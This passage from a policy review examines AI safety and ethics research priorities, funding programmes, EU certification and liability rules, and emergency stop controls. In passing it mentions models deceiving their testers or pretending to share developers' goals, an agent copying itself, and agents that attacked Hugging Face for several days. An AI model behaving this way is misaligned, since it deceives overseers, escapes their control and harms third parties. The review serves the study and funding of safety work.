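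Others reject the division between the two fields, as the chairs of the AAAI's 2025 chapter on ethics and safety did. Roytburg and Miller argue that the fields could share methods. Tools that safety researchers build to look inside a model could help auditors find out why it treats women and men differently. Ethics researchers' methods for involving the public in designing a system could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI should follow.

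Different problems can also have the same cause. A company that cuts its testing to keep up with a competitor may not notice that its model rejects qualified job applicants from one ethnic group or that it helps users write malware. A rule requiring longer tests would give testers time to find both faults.

Near-term and long-term concerns are also becoming harder to separate. Saeri and colleagues' panel saw a serious chance of catastrophe within five years both from dangerous capabilities, which are usually treated as a safety topic, and from inequality and unemployment, which usually fall under ethics or economics.

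The overlap is limited, however. Filtering bioweapons research out of training data doesn't help someone unfairly refused a loan, and a study of biased lending won't stop an agent from copying itself. Roytburg and Miller propose joint tests in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat groups fairly. Such a test would be useful if a model had to pass each half separately. If the halves were combined into one score, high security could offset unfairness. Funders can advance both safety and fairness by supporting work on testing, on tools for examining models, and on companies' incentives to release too early, but for most other topics they still have to choose between the two.

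### One word, different research

Transparency is a priority in five of the table's seven columns, but it doesn't mean the same thing in all five. If a program stops a family's housing benefit, for example, at least four different research projects could be described as making that program more transparent.

- A lawyer wants the family to receive reasons it can use in an appeal. Researchers would study which explanations help people notice and challenge mistakes.
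- A machine-learning researcher wants to know which patterns inside the model produced the decision. This means developing methods for examining neural networks, and checking that the results are accurate.
- An auditor wants to know where the training data came from and who approved the program. The research would be about records and access, and might not involve looking at the model at all.
- A specialist in groups of AI agents wants to see what the benefit program and the tax office's program told each other. O'Brien and colleagues have an area for this, called transparency and communication between agents.

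Success in one project may do little for the others. Engineers might work out exactly how the model reached its decision and still be unable to explain it to the family. Or the family might receive a clear, persuasive letter whose reasons have nothing to do with how the model decided.

O'Donovan and colleagues had to separate some of these meanings when they sorted the researchers' worries. They put answers about models that nobody can interpret under "black box" (3.8%), and answers about secrecy in how companies develop and use AI under "transparency" (0.6%). Stahl and colleagues' panel instead scored a single item covering the public's need to understand and inspect how systems make decisions and how those decisions affect people. A high score for that item could justify funding the lawyer, the machine-learning researcher or the auditor.

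The choice between these projects also depends on who makes it. O'Donovan and colleagues report that, given a choice between more accurate systems and better explained ones, AI researchers were on average less concerned about explanation than the British public. A funder who asks only AI researchers what "transparency" should mean is therefore less likely to hear the case for the family's letter.

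## Have the priorities been acted on?

Funders now spend far more on AI safety research than they did in 2015, and much of the money goes to topics that expert panels recommended. It is harder to show that the panels caused the spending, or that companies and governments have used the results.

A panel's priorities can have three separate effects: a funder pays for research, researchers make progress, and somebody puts the results to use. If a panel asks for better ways to notice when a hospital's diagnostic program has started making mistakes, a research council might spend £2 million without anyone solving the problem. Even if a university team solved it, hospitals might not install the software.

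### Why panels rarely get clear credit

Showing that a panel caused a grant requires knowing what the funder would have done without the panel. Funders and panellists follow the same news, so when a new model deceives its testers, both are likely to become interested in deception. Some panellists also advise funders or apply to them for money, and would have promoted the same ideas anyway.

Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a large call for safety research whose topics overlap with those of the first Singapore Consensus and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Neither publication can have influenced the call, which closed on 15 April 2025, because the Singapore meeting took place later that month and the survey report came out in May.

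A better test might be to compare later funding for statements that only just reached consensus in the 2017–18 consultation with later funding for those that only just missed it. If the panel's votes influenced funders, the first group should have received more. But the organisers didn't publish the votes on most of the failed statements, and a few dozen statements would probably be too few to show a difference.

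### The grants that followed the 2015 letter

The best-documented link between a research agenda and a grant programme dates from January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research days after the open letter appeared. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed. Kumar (2015) writes in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that this agreement led him to fund the programme.

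Kumar was writing for the institute that received the money, and Musk was already interested in the subject. He had attended the Puerto Rico conference and was an adviser to the Cambridge research centre CSER, as CSER (2015) noted when it announced his gift. The letter may have affected the timing or size of his gift more than whether he gave.

The agenda's influence on the topics is clearer, because the institute published it alongside the call for proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, worth about $7 million in total. Three projects were about AI systems that learn people's preferences by watching them, an approach the agenda had suggested under validity. Others covered the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, and machines that explain their decisions. Most of the money was for technical research, but economists, lawyers and ethicists could apply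 too.

The people who wrote the agenda also had ties to the funding programme. Max Tegmark was president of the institute, Daniel Dewey helped to run the programme, and Stuart Russell led one of the winning projects. A review panel chose the winners, so these ties aren't evidence of favouritism, but they do make the programme weak evidence that the agenda could persuade a funder with no connection to its writers.

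Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought the programme would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision and reports that staff thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere. If other funders would have provided $2 million of the $7 million, for example, the programme added only $5 million of research.

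They also didn't expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding, and thought the main risk was that the research wouldn't be useful. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had already dropped out after finalists heard that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. A good list of priorities can't prevent this kind of mistake, because it comes from how a programme treats its applicants.

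### What funders pay for now

The table compares five programmes with the recommendations they match most closely.

| Programme | Amount | Topics | Closest recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | About $7 million | Technical safety, economics, weapons, policy | Most of the 2015 agenda |
| Open Philanthropy call, 2025 | Roughly $40 million planned | 21 areas of technical safety | Tests for deception; control of untrusted models |
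| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Making advanced AI act as people intend | Development and control, in the Singapore Consensus |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Protecting infrastructure and public services | Societal resilience, in the 2026 Consensus |
| British AI Security Institute, October 2026 plan | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | Testing, in nearly every exercise |

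Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* marks eight of its 21 areas as favourites. They include experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and ways to estimate how often a model will do something very rare and harmful. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey also rated some similar work highly.

Open Philanthropy also asked for theoretical work on why training leads a model to one solution when others would fit the data equally well. The most similar area in the survey ranked last, perhaps more because of different time horizons than real disagreement. The survey asked about progress within two years, whereas Open Philanthropy was willing to wait, noting that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable methods.

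The funder drew up the list with its own technical advisers. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, and didn't claim to have found the most important topics. The advisers were in effect a small private panel, and outsiders can't see how they disagreed.

None of the 21 areas concerns jobs, liability or discrimination. A separate call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, covers law and policy work, but only on catastrophic risks. A lawyer could apply to study who should pay after an AI-assisted biological attack, but probably not to study loan applicants who were unfairly rejected.

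Funding has since grown well beyond these sums. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was for $160 million, more than 20 times the 2015 programme.

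Coefficient Giving attributes this growth to rapid progress in AI, experts' belief that very powerful systems may arrive sooner than they had thought, and the prospect of other donors joining in. It doesn't mention any panel's research priorities, though experts' forecasts do seem to have influenced the amount.

The growth has also changed the main shortage. Coefficient Giving now says that its work is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. A panel that wanted to help such a funder might spend less time ranking topics and more on how to train or attract researchers.

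### British public money

Governments have followed on a smaller scale. The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose other backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. In February 2026 it announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant was about £450,000.

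Ministers promised a second round that summer. According to a later notice on the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An interruption like this matters for multi-year research because a team can't easily keep its staff while it waits for the next call.

The institute's other grants were for research on protecting the systems that society depends on, such as finance, health care and transport. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* traces this programme to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The institute therefore acted before the panel, which made societal resilience a main area of research in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

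In October 2026 the government announced a much larger package, including £165 million for biosecurity. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also mentions £10 million a year for research into AI's effects on jobs and industry, and £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. The Southampton panel had unanimously asked for such research. But by 2026 nearly everyone in politics was worried about employment, so ministers had reason enough to fund it without the 2018 panel's advice.

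Another British agency, ARIA, funds work on formal verification, as its *Funded projects* shows. This work was among the 2015 agenda's recommendations, but respondents to the 2025 survey rated it low. A public agency may still be right to support it, because private funding is hard to get for a method that specialists think is unlikely to succeed.

Testing and control are therefore well represented in these programmes, while explanations for lay people, discrimination and liability are not. Ordinary research councils and charities may still fund those topics under other headings.

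### How much AI research is about safety?

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5% of the 172,621 papers by American authors published from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1% for China. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has grown several-fold since then.

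Any such percentage depends on what counts as safety. *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory had to write its own definition because the field has no accepted one. A paper on keeping a warehouse robot's camera accurate in dim light might count as safety research or as ordinary engineering. Including privacy and bias, which the Southampton panel treated as part of responsible AI, would raise the percentage.

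The papers may also miss areas where AI does harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or a company's legal liabilities. It also found that only academics now studied ethics and bias. Companies are well placed to do the research they are neglecting because they have the best access to data on how people use their systems.

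### What happened to certification?

The Southampton panel voted 10–0 for certifying AI and defining criteria for safety. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly meets this priority. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a developer must check it against requirements such as those on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include programs that assess loan applicants.

Most developers, however, assess their own systems. The law requires an outside body to do the assessment only for some systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need independent inspection. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval rules. Europe has stronger requirements than it did in 2018, but they fall short of what most people would understand by certification.

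The duties also haven't started. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect six days before the first deadline postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards describing how developers could comply. The panel had asked for both certification and criteria, but the EU passed the law before it had the criteria.

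### Stopping a system in 35 seconds

The AI Act also requires the kind of stop controls the panel asked for. High-risk systems must have a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state, which is very close to what Taylor and colleagues recommended. This requirement is subject to the same delay.

Some developers have built controls for their own use in the meantime. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. How long a badly behaved agent can continue depends on more than that:

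time running = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt.

An agent that sends ten requests a second can send 350 in the 35 seconds it takes to halt it, and 864,000 if nobody notices it for a day. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Coefficient Giving describes the attack as lasting several days. Noticing such an attack an hour sooner would help far more than cutting the time it takes to halt the agents from 35 seconds to five.

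A central halt also can't stop a copy of a model on somebody else's computer. Nor does it settle when stopping makes things worse, which was the question behind the panel's one dissenting vote. For example, an agent halted halfway through reorganising a hospital's records may leave some patients with two files and others with none. Researchers still need to find out how to stop agents at a point from which people can recover.

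### Who pays when AI does harm?

The EU has settled part of the liability question that the panel wanted researchers to study. A new Product Liability Directive replaces the one from 1985 and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for example through an update or what the system has learned. A court may presume that a product was defective when the case is so technical that an injured person would struggle to prove it.

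The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone hurt by a faulty household robot will therefore have a clearer claim than someone unfairly turned down by a bank's program.

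An American court may decide whether anyone is at fault when AI systems interact in ways their designers didn't predict, a question that troubled the Southampton panel. One panellist had expected that no designer could have predicted such interactions, so nobody would be at fault. But on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, other developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have known what a large group of agents would do.

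### Is research the main obstacle?

The summary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". The conclusion is more cautious, saying that researchers had known for years how to mitigate "some prominent" incidents. The paper doesn't count or list the incidents, so readers can't check the proportion. But many of the contributors are researchers, who stand to gain from calls for more research, so their doubt about whether science is the main bottleneck is more credible.

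If they are right, new methods will achieve little until companies have better reasons to use the old ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of labels and watermarks for AI-generated images. These are imperfect, but the largest barrier is that companies haven't agreed on standards and built them into their products. OpenAI's recent changes also fit this explanation. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and this change required no scientific discovery.

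One objection is that past incidents are a poor guide to future harm. Suppose that 100 incidents a year cost $1 million each, and existing methods could prevent 90 of them. Suppose also that each year brings a 1% chance of a $50 billion accident that no existing method can prevent. The expected harm per year is

$100 million + 1% × $50 billion = $600 million.

In an example with invented figures, every company adopting every existing method would prevent nine in ten incidents but reduce the expected harm by only $90 million, or 15%. Bengio and colleagues do write that today's science doesn't adequately cover some severe risks.

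Adoption can also depend on research, so the two shouldn't be treated as alternatives. Few companies will voluntarily monitor an agent if doing so doubles the cost of running it, but many more might if researchers reduce the extra cost to 2%. Enforcement can depend on research as well, because a regulator can't easily punish a developer for inadequate tests until someone has worked out what an adequate test is. The EU's missing standards are an example.

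Whether more research or stronger incentives would help most probably depends on the risk. Known methods would prevent much of the harm from sexual deepfakes, or from agents with access to files they don't need, so a law or a large fine might do more good there than another research grant. But no known safeguard on open-weight models reliably survives retraining, so better incentives alone can't keep those models from helping someone make a biological weapon.

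Incentives need research of their own, but few recommendations address them directly. One that does is the Southampton panel's request for research on how law can ensure responsible behaviour. Open Philanthropy's technical call leaves out policy research, as do the largest technical agendas.
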